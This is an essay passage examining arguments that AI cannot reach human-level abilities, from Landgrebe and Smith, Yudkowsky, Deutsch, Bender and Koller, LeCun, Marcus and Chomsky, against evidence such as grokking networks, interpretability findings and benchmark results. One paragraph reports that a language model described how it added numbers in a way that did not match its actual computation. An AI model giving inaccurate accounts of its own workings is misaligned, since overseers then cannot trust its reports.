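A defender could also argue that human behaviour includes nearly everything, because people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including ciphers whose outputs nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people do carry out arbitrary algorithms, because their working memory is small. He also points out that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key, no program can predict the output.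 Another person couldn't predict it either, so a machine that fails here has not fallen short of human ability.

Van Rooij and colleagues respond to evidence that AI systems already behave in human-like ways by arguing that the systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that if you think your AI is very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". They cite real cases in which an apparent likeness disappeared under stricter tests. But if every apparent success counts as a sign of bad testing, no observation could count against applying the theorem to human behaviour, and the proof never established that it applies. The dispute continued in 2026, when *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's criticism. That year van Rooij and Guest also published a paper about the dangers of combining psychology with AI, and Radboud University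 quotes van Rooij as warning researchers not to treat AI as "a cheat code".

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues against the broad claim that no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if the task is intractable, either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good argument against that claim, but it doesn't directly apply to the theorem, because evolution did not work by copying examples of human behaviour.

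Children come closer to Dr. Ingenia's situation. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years and from a limited number of examples, partly because they are born with brains that favour some generalisations over others (an inductive bias). So human behaviour is learnable with the right bias. This does not show that engineers can find such a bias, and van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to find one.

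### Where "no known way" becomes "no way"

Landgrebe and Smith openly move from saying that no one knows how to do something to saying that it is impossible. Rapaport quotes their statement that it is impossible to model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics", but they drop the word "existing" when they conclude that AGI is impossible. Similarly, they write that "we have no idea" how to build a tiny motor that could withstand the flow of the bloodstream, or where its energy could come from. Rapaport remarks that this may be a polite way of saying that there is no way, but taken literally it describes only what people know now. Without this step, their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that engineers are unlikely to succeed by writing down equations for the brain. Their argument about changing environments does not depend on the step, but people cope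 with such environments, which counts against it.

Lucas did not argue from ignorance, because Gödel's theorem covers all formal systems of the relevant kind, known and unknown. His argument fails because it assumes that people know they are consistent, which nobody has shown. Penrose came closer to arguing from ignorance when he considered whether mathematicians might use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound. He could not see how natural selection would have produced it, since a talent for advanced mathematics would not have helped our remote ancestors. He thought a general ability to understand would have helped them, but that ability might itself be a fallible algorithm that people later applied to mathematics. Penrose needed to rule out every way such an algorithm could arise, but he only had a reason to doubt one of them.

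The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues also covers methods that nobody has invented, so it does not infer that something is impossible because nobody knows how to do it. The theorem is sound, but it addresses a different problem. Someone trying to repair the argument could introduce that inference by claiming that human behaviour must be as hard to learn as an arbitrary source because nobody has shown that it has enough structure to be learnable. The reverse mistake would be to conclude that human behaviour is learnable because the proof fails. Guerzhoy avoids both mistakes. He writes that nobody has proved either claim, that people may never find the right inductive biases, and that van Rooij and colleagues are correct to say there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

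A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Proving that a machine could match people would require the same description. Guerzhoy therefore expects that if a system with human-level language ever appears, it will do so before anyone has proved it possible.

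## How machines learned arithmetic before anyone could explain how

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the physicist David Deutsch both believed that intelligent machines are possible, but they doubted that anyone could build one without first understanding intelligence. Yudkowsky argued for this view in 2007 with a story about addition, and Deutsch argued for it in 2012 from the nature of creativity. Addition is a convenient test case because engineers have since trained networks to add, and researchers have analyzed some of those networks to find out how they do it.

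### A world that cannot explain addition

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a world where people evolved the ability to count and add sheep but have no idea how they do it. Their pocket calculators look up sums in a giant table that experts typed in by hand. The table covers starting values only up to a hundred, so 200 + 200 gives an error. The best experts think it will take at least a century to make a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

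Some people in this world doubt that machines will ever really add. One says the nature of arithmetic is probably too hard for humans ever to understand. Another argues from Gödel's theorem that the brain must use quantum physics to add. A third describes a "Chinese Calculator", modelled on Searle's Chinese room, and says it never deals with real numbers because it only shuffles labels.

Others are optimistic. They want to store more facts, or build a machine that learns as children do, by looking at sets of apples. They also suggest letting the machine read sums on the Web, copying evolution, making arithmetic "emerge" from the bottom up, or scanning a whole brain. One man is waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, which he expects on 27 April 2031 between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Another proposes training neural networks, which would do arithmetic without their creators ever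 understanding how.

The doubters are wrong, because an ordinary calculator represents numbers by their digits and works out any sum that fits in its memory. They mistake their own ignorance for a property of arithmetic. But Yudkowsky thought the optimists were avoiding the same problem. He wrote that people who call addition unknowable and people who call it emergent both fail to admit that they lack an insight they could get.

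He thought it was dangerous to believe things that you could not work out again for yourself, just as the calculators stored 21 + 16 = 37 only because someone had typed it in. He also thought it was dangerous to "dance around basic confusions" instead of removing them. From this second point he concluded, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." He thought people who cannot see why their scheme would fail are usually ignorant of the obstacles, like someone who shoots blindfolded at a distant target and shouts that nobody can prove the shot will miss.

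Yudkowsky supported this with an example from the history of AI. If your burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if you then hear that there was a small earthquake nearby, the earthquake probably set it off. Researchers devised dozens of special logics for this kind of reasoning and kept patching them. Judea Pearl then handled it properly with Bayesian networks and explained why the logics had failed. The example shows that one problem needed an insight, but not that every problem does, and Yudkowsky chose it because it fitted his argument.

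One early reader replied that a blind shot is at least more likely to hit than no shot. Another compared AGI to the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. That risk is a good reason not to shoot blindfolded, but it doesn't affect whether the shot can hit.

### Adding on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did what the man with the neural networks had proposed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way, except that they start again after 12.

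Nanda and colleagues trained the network on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. At each step, the training program compared the network's outputs with the right answers and slightly adjusted the network's weights to make the right answers score higher. Nobody programmed in a method of addition, and each number entered the network as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input marked 8 as closer to 7 than to 90.

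The network learned a method that works like turning the hand of a clock. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30°. Adding 5 and 9 means starting at 12 and turning the hand 150° for the 5, then another 270° for the 9. That makes 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2. This is the right answer on a 12-hour clock, because 5 + 9 is 14, which leaves 2 after subtracting 12.

The network has no hand to turn, but it can hold the cosine and sine of an angle, which together fix a position on the dial. School trigonometry gives the position for the sum of two angles:

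cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

With *A* = 150° and *B* = 270°, the first line gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5 and the second gives (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network's first stage turns each label into cosines and sines, and its middle stages combine them using these two formulas. The last stage scores every possible answer *c*, with the highest score when the position for *c* matches that of the sum.

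One dial would be enough if the network computed exactly, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five dials. For each unit, their hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps, where a step is 1/113 of a turn. On the first dial, eight units move the hand 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started, so an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The wrong answer also scores fairly high on two of the other dials, but below zero on the remaining two. If all five count equally, the wrong answer gets about 1.4 in total and the right answer gets 5.

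Nanda and colleagues found a pattern that looked like this method, then tested whether the network relied on it. They removed the five dials' frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it performed slightly better than before.

Their network also shows that judging a learning system too early can be misleading. It soon got every training example right while still failing on pairs it had not seen, so a tester at that point could reasonably have concluded that it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The dials had been forming gradually inside the network well before the jump, which came when training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with them.

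In 2007 one of the first readers of Yudkowsky's parable asked how a brain could generalise at all. He wrote that, according to learning theory, a system has to limit its complexity to do more than fit its past data, yet the brain has about 10¹² connections. Nanda and colleagues' network raises the same puzzle on a small scale, since it has more than 200,000 adjustable weights for about 3,800 examples. It had room to memorise everything, and at first it did. A penalty on large weights, one of the standard ways to limit complexity, pushed it further, and the late jump did not occur without such a penalty.

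Later researchers found similar methods in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a different type of network also used cosines and sines, and confirms that the network's accuracy depended on them by altering its weights. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings, and that some simple networks used every available frequency, which for 113 numbers would be 56 dials instead of five. The dial method also doesn't explain how networks learn other tasks, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it elegant but specific to this kind of addition.

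Mathematicians have understood addition on a dial for centuries, and any programmer could have written a program for it, but nobody knew how the trained network did it. The training used pairs of numbers with their correct sums, rather than what mathematicians knew, and the people in the parable could have supplied those pairs by counting sheep. The parable overlooks one difficulty they would have had, since computers train networks by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic. That difficulty arises only because the parable is about arithmetic. A computer doesn't have to be intelligent to train a network to do something intelligent.

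Yudkowsky was right that the numbers needed internal structure. In the parable, philosophers insist that the label "thirty-seven" needs no internal parts because it gets its meaning from its relations to other labels. He replied that a computer chip can add large numbers because it represents each one as 32 ordered binary digits. The network needed structure too, and came to represent each number as a set of positions on circles. But training produced that structure from bare labels and examples of how they relate.

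### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Developers trained language models to predict text, some of which contained sums, but did not set out to teach them addition. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, got every two-digit addition in its test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The company searched the training text for the three-digit additions in the test and found fewer than 1% of them. The model could not simply have been looking up the answers, but nobody could explain at the time how it got them.

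Part of an explanation came five years later, for a different model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the answer, at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table for single digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

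The researchers tested this by interfering with the model. The part that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that don't look like sums. For example, the model used it to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

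The researchers also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums without such help. So a system's account of its method may not show how it works. The people in the parable are in a similar position, since they can add but cannot look inside themselves to see how they do it.

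Other researchers have found related mechanisms. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three language models with six to eight billion weights each and found that they represent a number roughly as a point on a spiral. The distance along the spiral gives the number's size, and the position around the turns gives its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add by combining these spirals, much as the small network combined dials, though Kantamneni and Tegmark could not say exactly how. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues instead found many simple rules of thumb, such as one that favours answers within a certain range. The two accounts may describe the same calculation at different levels of detail, but nobody has yet combined them into a complete explanation.

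The man who proposed neural networks was therefore right that people could train them to add without understanding how, but wrong that their creators would never understand it, at least for the small network, which researchers have explained nearly completely. He is still mostly right about large models. Anthropic writes, "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", and adds that even for short, simple inputs its method captures only a fraction of the model's calculation. Its researchers needed a few hours to make sense of what they found for an input of only tens of words.

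### Did the parable predict badly?

In July 2023 a critic argued on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, that the parable had aged badly. One opinion ridiculed in the parable is that a machine should learn to understand natural language and then learn the rest from the Web. The critic pointed out that language models came from a very similar approach and perform well on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

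The critic also thought the parable went wrong by comparing intelligence to arithmetic. Learning to read is an absurdly roundabout way to learn to add, because understanding language is not part of arithmetic. But it is part of what people mean by intelligence, and much human knowledge is written down, so learning to read is not an absurd route to intelligence. The comparison would work if intelligence had a simple core from which language and everything else followed, and the critic supposed that Yudkowsky had believed this. Language models are some evidence against it, because developers built them without finding such a core. The critic didn't claim that they settle the matter, since there could still be a simple principle of intelligence that nobody has found because learning from text turned out to be easier.

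Some commenters replied that the parable's lesson was that certain lines of research do not make a confusing thing less confusing, and that it was not about what people can build. A language model that adds does not explain addition, any more than a person who adds does. Natural selection had already produced people who could do all these things without understanding them, so language models provided no new example.

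The commenters are right about the second moral, which is advice about how to gain understanding. Training GPT-3 would have been a poor way to find out what addition is. But Yudkowsky also wrote that the clever ideas "never work" and that an idea won't work until you know that it will. Those are claims about what people can build, and the history of trained networks counts against them. The parable itself contains a counterexample, because its people got their ability to add from evolution, a process that involves no insight into arithmetic.

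Yudkowsky's claim can be defended in a weaker form. The developers of language models didn't understand addition or conversation in the way he had in mind, but they did understand how to train large networks, which took decades of research and many failed ideas. Builders still need an insight, but it may be an insight into a process that finds solutions rather than into the solution itself. This version is more plausible than what Yudkowsky wrote, but it no longer gives a reason to laugh at the man with the neural networks. In 2007 the man lacked a good enough training method, a large enough computer and enough data, and he could look for all of these without knowing what arithmetic is.

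### Deutsch's argument that explanation must come first

Deutsch made a more careful case in his essay *Creative Blocks*, which the magazine Aeon published in 2012. In the abridged version that the Oxford Martin School (2012) reproduces, he writes that AGI "must be possible". This is a form of the existence argument and relies on the unproven premise that a computer can simulate a brain. Yet he also thought that the field had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years. He blamed this on bad philosophy. By an AGI he meant a program with every mental ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. His argument runs roughly like this:

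1. Programmers normally begin by specifying which outputs they want.
2. Nobody can specify new explanations in that way, because whoever wrote down the acceptable ones would already have created them.
3. An automatic search cannot find a creative program either, because judging the candidates takes the very ability that the programmers are trying to produce.
4. So somebody has to explain how creativity works before anyone can program it.

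A program that converts temperatures is easy to specify because the right answers are known, such as 212 °F for 100 °C. Deutsch contrasted it with a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together, for which nobody has an acceptable answer, let alone a list of them. He compared hoping to create an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are built tall enough.

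Deutsch gave a reason why programmers who lack an explanation would fail, so he was not arguing from ignorance. His conclusion rules out some ways of building an AGI but leaves AGI itself possible. His reason doesn't hold up well, though. Readers debated it in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion that quotes the essay at length. One pointed out that a programmer doesn't need a list of acceptable explanations of dark matter, because a program could generate hypotheses and check them against existing measurements. Another answered that generating hypotheses at random would take impossibly long, and that nobody knew how to find the reasonable ones quickly. Both were right, because a program can test whether an answer is good without already containing it, so step 2 fails, but the test doesn't provide an efficient way to search.

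Step 3 has a similar gap. Deutsch was thinking of evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary a set of candidates and keep the best. He argued that such a program cannot select candidates for their ability to converse like a person unless the judge can already do so. But judging can often be much simpler than the ability being judged. Deciding who has won a game of go requires only the rules, not the ability to play well. Developers train a language model by scoring its predictions of the next word in text that somebody has already written. Deutsch could object that neither example involves creating a new explanation of the world. He would then have to show that no simple score can lead to creativity, and his argument about specification does not show that.

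He also thought that learning from data was the wrong idea altogether. He wrote that for years he saw calendars on which the year began with 19, yet he was not surprised when it changed to 20, as he should have been if people simply expected the past to repeat itself. A reader replied that this depends on what a learner has seen. A program trained only on the years 1990 to 1999 would have no reason to predict 2000, but one trained on the whole century could learn that the digit to the left goes up whenever a 9 turns into a 0. Nanda and colleagues' network did something like this when it gave correct sums for thousands of pairs that were not among its examples. Another reader pointed out that all such methods fail when the process behind the data changes in a way that breaks their assumptions, though this limits people too.

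Deutsch was more optimistic, and thought a single idea might be all that was missing. He argued that because people can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, whatever produces this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA and ours. One reader objected that intelligence might need four ingredients, of which chimpanzees have three. The difference between the species would then be small, but someone building intelligence from nothing would still have to supply all four.

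### Builders that do not explain

Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the claim that an explanation has to come first. It produced creatures that can create explanations, at a time when there was no one to explain anything. Animals varied, and selection depended on whether they survived and had offspring. One of Deutsch's readers on LessWrong made this point and added that conversation was not even a goal of natural selection.

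Deutsch accepts that creativity evolved, and his later account of how weakens his own argument. Deutsch (2019) holds that our ancestors' great advantage was the ability to imitate complex behaviour that was new to them. To copy a toolmaker well, a learner has to guess what each action is for. This made creativity useful for preserving a culture long before people used it much for innovation. So on his account selection favoured good imitation, and creativity came with it. Developers also train language models to imitate people, at least to begin with. The models may not become creative in his sense, since predicting somebody's next word may be easier than working out what a toolmaker is trying to do. But Deutsch cannot argue that rewarding imitation never produces creativity, because he thinks it did so in our ancestors.

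In the same essay he objects that Bayesian updating, the rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can only choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, not produce a new one. That is true when someone has written down a short list of hypotheses, but nobody listed "turn each number into positions on five dials" before the network was trained. Training selected that method from the possible settings of the network's weights only in the sense that natural selection selects from possible sequences of DNA.

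Trained networks are better evidence than evolution about what engineers can do, because engineers made them, in years and with ordinary computers. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, across a whole planet, to get from the first animals to people. Our existence doesn't show that such a process is likely to succeed, because on a planet where it failed there would be nobody to notice. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion warned against equating natural evolution with the evolutionary algorithms that programmers write, which work on much simpler material.

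But addition is unusually easy to learn from examples. Every sum has one right answer, anyone can check it, and a computer can produce as many examples as the training requires. There are far fewer examples of creating scientific explanations, and it can take decades to find out whether an explanation is good. The networks that learned to add therefore disprove the general claim that builders must understand an ability before they can produce it, but they don't show which other abilities training can produce.

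Deutsch has not given up his view. The summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists his claims that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign that it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The last claim can be tested only if some achievement of a trained system would count as evidence of general intelligence, and Deutsch has since agreed to one. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that thinking is mainly a matter of choosing one's motivations, and that nobody can test for AGI as one tests software. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that solves quantum gravity (reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity) and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch replied that this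 would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If developers got such a model by training, before anyone had explained creativity, he would have to accept that the explanation did not need to come first.

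## Limits predicted for language models, and what happened

Deutsch named a result that would change his mind, but no model has produced it yet. Other critics of language models made claims that people could check within a few years. Checking them fairly requires knowing what kind of system each critic meant. Since 2022, developers have usually trained language models not only to predict text but also to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and many models can also take in images or use tools, such as one that runs code. A success by one of these later systems doesn't refute a claim that a model could not learn something from text alone.

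### The octopus and the bear

*To Dissect an Octopus* traces one of these disputes to a Twitter discussion in 2018. Two years later Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both linguists, defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey:

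*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Each pair (*e*, *i*) in *M* matches an expression *e* with an intention *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a certain window. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns only from text is never given the intentions.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her, she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no help,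 and that any system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

This last claim is about performance, so it needs more support than the claim about meaning. Bender and Koller gave the missing half of each pair as an obstacle to learning people's intentions, but it prevents good answers only if good answers require knowing those intentions. They considered whether the octopus could memorise replies instead, and rejected this because people keep saying new things, so it would have to memorise infinitely many. But a system can also generalise, as the small network that learned to add did with pairs of numbers it had never seen. Their prediction about performance therefore depends partly on not seeing another way to produce good answers. They also noted that Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and wrote that we should not expect machines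 to learn meaning from form alone either. That is evidence about children, and machines may learn differently.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the bear question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, came out in 2020, and the writer Gwern Branwen soon published some sensible answers it gave to the same question. Today's chatbots handle such questions routinely, but they have had further training, and Bender and Koller had said their argument doesn't cover systems whose training data specify how pieces of text are related in meaning.

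Bender and Koller gave the example of a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never runs any of it. They thought it could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes tests, which list inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted this, but thought a developer would have to equip the model to interpret the tests. In fact the model can learn from them by predicting text. If a file contains the comment "add(2, 3) returns 5", a model that has worked out what "add" does will predict the 5 better than one that has not, and training favours better predictions. Ordinary text is also full of such traces of the world outside it. Bender and Koller counted the tests as "grounding" rather than form. If we count all these traces that way, no model trained on real text has learned from form alone,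 so their argument applies to none of them.

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a simpler case in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which moves flip the opponent's discs. The researchers could then read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So a system can learn about a hidden world from form alone, at least when that world is an Othello board, which is much easier to reconstruct than people's intentions.

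Bender and Koller described a result that would seem to contradict them. If a model learned from separate texts in two languages, with no translations to connect them, and then translated as well as models trained on translations, it would seem to have learned meaning from form. Language models now translate well, but they have not provided a clean test. In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster found that the training text of PaLM, a Google model, happened to contain more than 30 million pairs of translated passages. Bender and Koller also suggested that such a success could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. If they took that view, the result would not count against them.

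Their prediction about the bear has failed, but they can still dismiss any test a model passes as not "sufficiently sensitive." Their claim about understanding is still disputed.

### An object on a moving table

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more specific claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. His example was an object on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and said that a model trained on text would therefore never learn it, however powerful it was.

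The claim was about performance and training on text alone. LeCun gave a reason, which was that the information is missing from text, but this is false. Physics textbooks discuss boxes on the backs of trucks. A box moves with the truck without slipping as long as the truck's acceleration is no more than

*a* = *μg*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures the grip between the surfaces. If *μ* is 0.4, the limit is 0.4 × 9.8 ≈ 3.9 metres per second per second. Other texts take the fact for granted. If a character in a novel wheels a trolley across the room and pours tea from the pot on it, the pot must have moved with the trolley. LeCun seems to have thought only about what writers explain, and to have overlooked what readers can infer.

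Chatbots answered LeCun's question correctly soon afterwards, but people had rated their answers during training, so they may not have learned this from text alone. GPT-3 had learned only from text, and OpenAI had tested it in 2020 on questions about everyday physical tasks, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-3 chose the right one 81% of the time without seeing any examples, compared with about 95% for people and 50% for guessing. OpenAI suspected that some of the questions had appeared in the training text, but leaving those out lowered the score by only about three points. So text alone had taught GPT-3 a good deal about physical objects before LeCun spoke, though less than people know.

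LeCun's broader argument was about what machines learn by observation. He pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while cars that had practised for millions of hours in simulation still could not drive themselves properly. He thought people learn faster because they already have a model of how the world works, which they learn as babies, mostly by watching. He wanted machines to learn such models by predicting what happens next in videos. He explained that this is harder than predicting text because a network can score each of roughly 100,000 words, but nobody can list all the ways a video might continue. "We just have no idea how to do this properly," he said.

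He didn't conclude that it was impossible. He called prediction of this kind the best shot at the moment, and his answer to whether machines could match people in every domain was an "unqualified yes". He had no idea how machines could learn to break a plan into smaller plans, and he listed this as one of the main challenges for research.

### Marcus's wall

In March 2022, two months after LeCun's interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. In an earlier critical appraisal, *Deep Learning*, Marcus had asked whether it was approaching a wall.

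Marcus was replying to people who thought that bigger networks and more data would be enough. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. According to their formula, if data and computing power are not the bottleneck, the error is proportional to

*N*⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶,

where *N* is the number of adjustable weights. A model ten times as large therefore has about 84% of the error (10⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶ ≈ 0.84). Marcus objected that this was an observed trend and might not continue, and that predicting words well is not the same as comprehension. Both points are right. The formula itself also implies diminishing returns, because each further cut of 16% requires another tenfold increase. But it doesn't say what a model with a slightly lower error will be able to do.

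Marcus's evidence came from models of the time. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Research had found that larger models improved little on some measures of truthfulness and common sense. In a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on hand-written rules had beaten the best deep-learning entry three to one. Marcus proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, so he thought the limit he had found applied to one method rather than to all machines.

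Language models did not stop improving in 2022. GPT-4, released in 2023, was much more capable than GPT-3. Marcus conceded in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that developers had fixed many individual mistakes, but he still blamed the remaining ones on the models' lack of an internal account of how events unfold.

By 2025 Marcus had better evidence about scaling. In February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. According to OpenAI, it solved 37% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, a large improvement on the 9% solved by GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model. But o3-mini, a smaller model trained by reward to reason at length, solved 87%, so the reward training had achieved more. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus wrote that a key claim of his essay had been about "pure scaling", and that he had written the essay "too soon". In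 Fortune (2025), he said that its central paragraphs were the ones about holes in the scaling argument.

### Chomsky and impossible languages

In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times. They wrote that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". Their main complaint was that a program might predict that an apple will fall, but real intelligence also involves knowing why it falls and what could not happen. Besides this complaint about understanding, they made claims about performance.

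Chomsky and his co-authors suggested that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The sentence ordinarily means that it is no use talking to John, and ChatGPT gave that meaning when readers asked about it. Chomsky and his co-authors had described a possible error without showing that ChatGPT made it.

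Chomsky and his colleagues wrote that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", whereas people are born able to learn only languages of a certain kind. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English in ways that no human language resembles, for example by shuffling the words of each sentence or by placing a verb's marker exactly four words after it, and trained small language models on these versions and on ordinary English. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, so the claim of equal facility was false. But the differences were small for some of the altered languages, so Chomsky could still say that people would find those languages much harder than the models did.

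### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models trained by reward to write out long chains of reasoning, and reported "a complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain level of difficulty. The title suggests that the models' thinking is an illusion, but the experiments measured performance and could not establish that alone.

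One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed completely at ten disks. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better when the researchers gave them the method.

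Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a reply that listed an AI model as co-author. He pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so the models could not have passed. He also argued that some answers were too long for the models to write. For 15 disks, a model has to list 32,767 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), the full list takes over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.

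The first point is correct, and the second applies to the largest puzzles. But a ten-disk puzzle needs only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models failed that too. One model also failed a river puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen later said his reply began as a joke and contained errors.

Small slips could explain part of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is

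*p*^(2ⁿ − 1).

A solver who knows the method perfectly but makes one error in a thousand moves on average (*p* = 0.999) would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, and so would also seem to collapse. LeCun has used similar reasoning to argue that models which write one word after another must go wrong in long answers. His argument assumes that a model cannot detect and correct its errors, which reasoning models sometimes do.

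In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. They told a language model the strategy, had separate runs of the model choose each move, and let the runs vote. Voting reduces errors because independent runs rarely make the same mistake. If each run is wrong 1% of the time, at least two of three will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This result doesn't refute Apple's finding, which was about a single model working alone, but it shows that the finding was not a limit on what people can build out of language models.

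### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the original ARC-AGI puzzles, designed so that memorised answers would not help. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of a later set, but in December 2024 the company's reasoning model o3 reached 76%. Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, has since introduced harder tests. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so players have to discover the goal by acting. People can solve all of these worlds, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%.

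In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the game. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare the model with others. Even this lower figure shows that a score near zero was very weak evidence of what models would do six months later.

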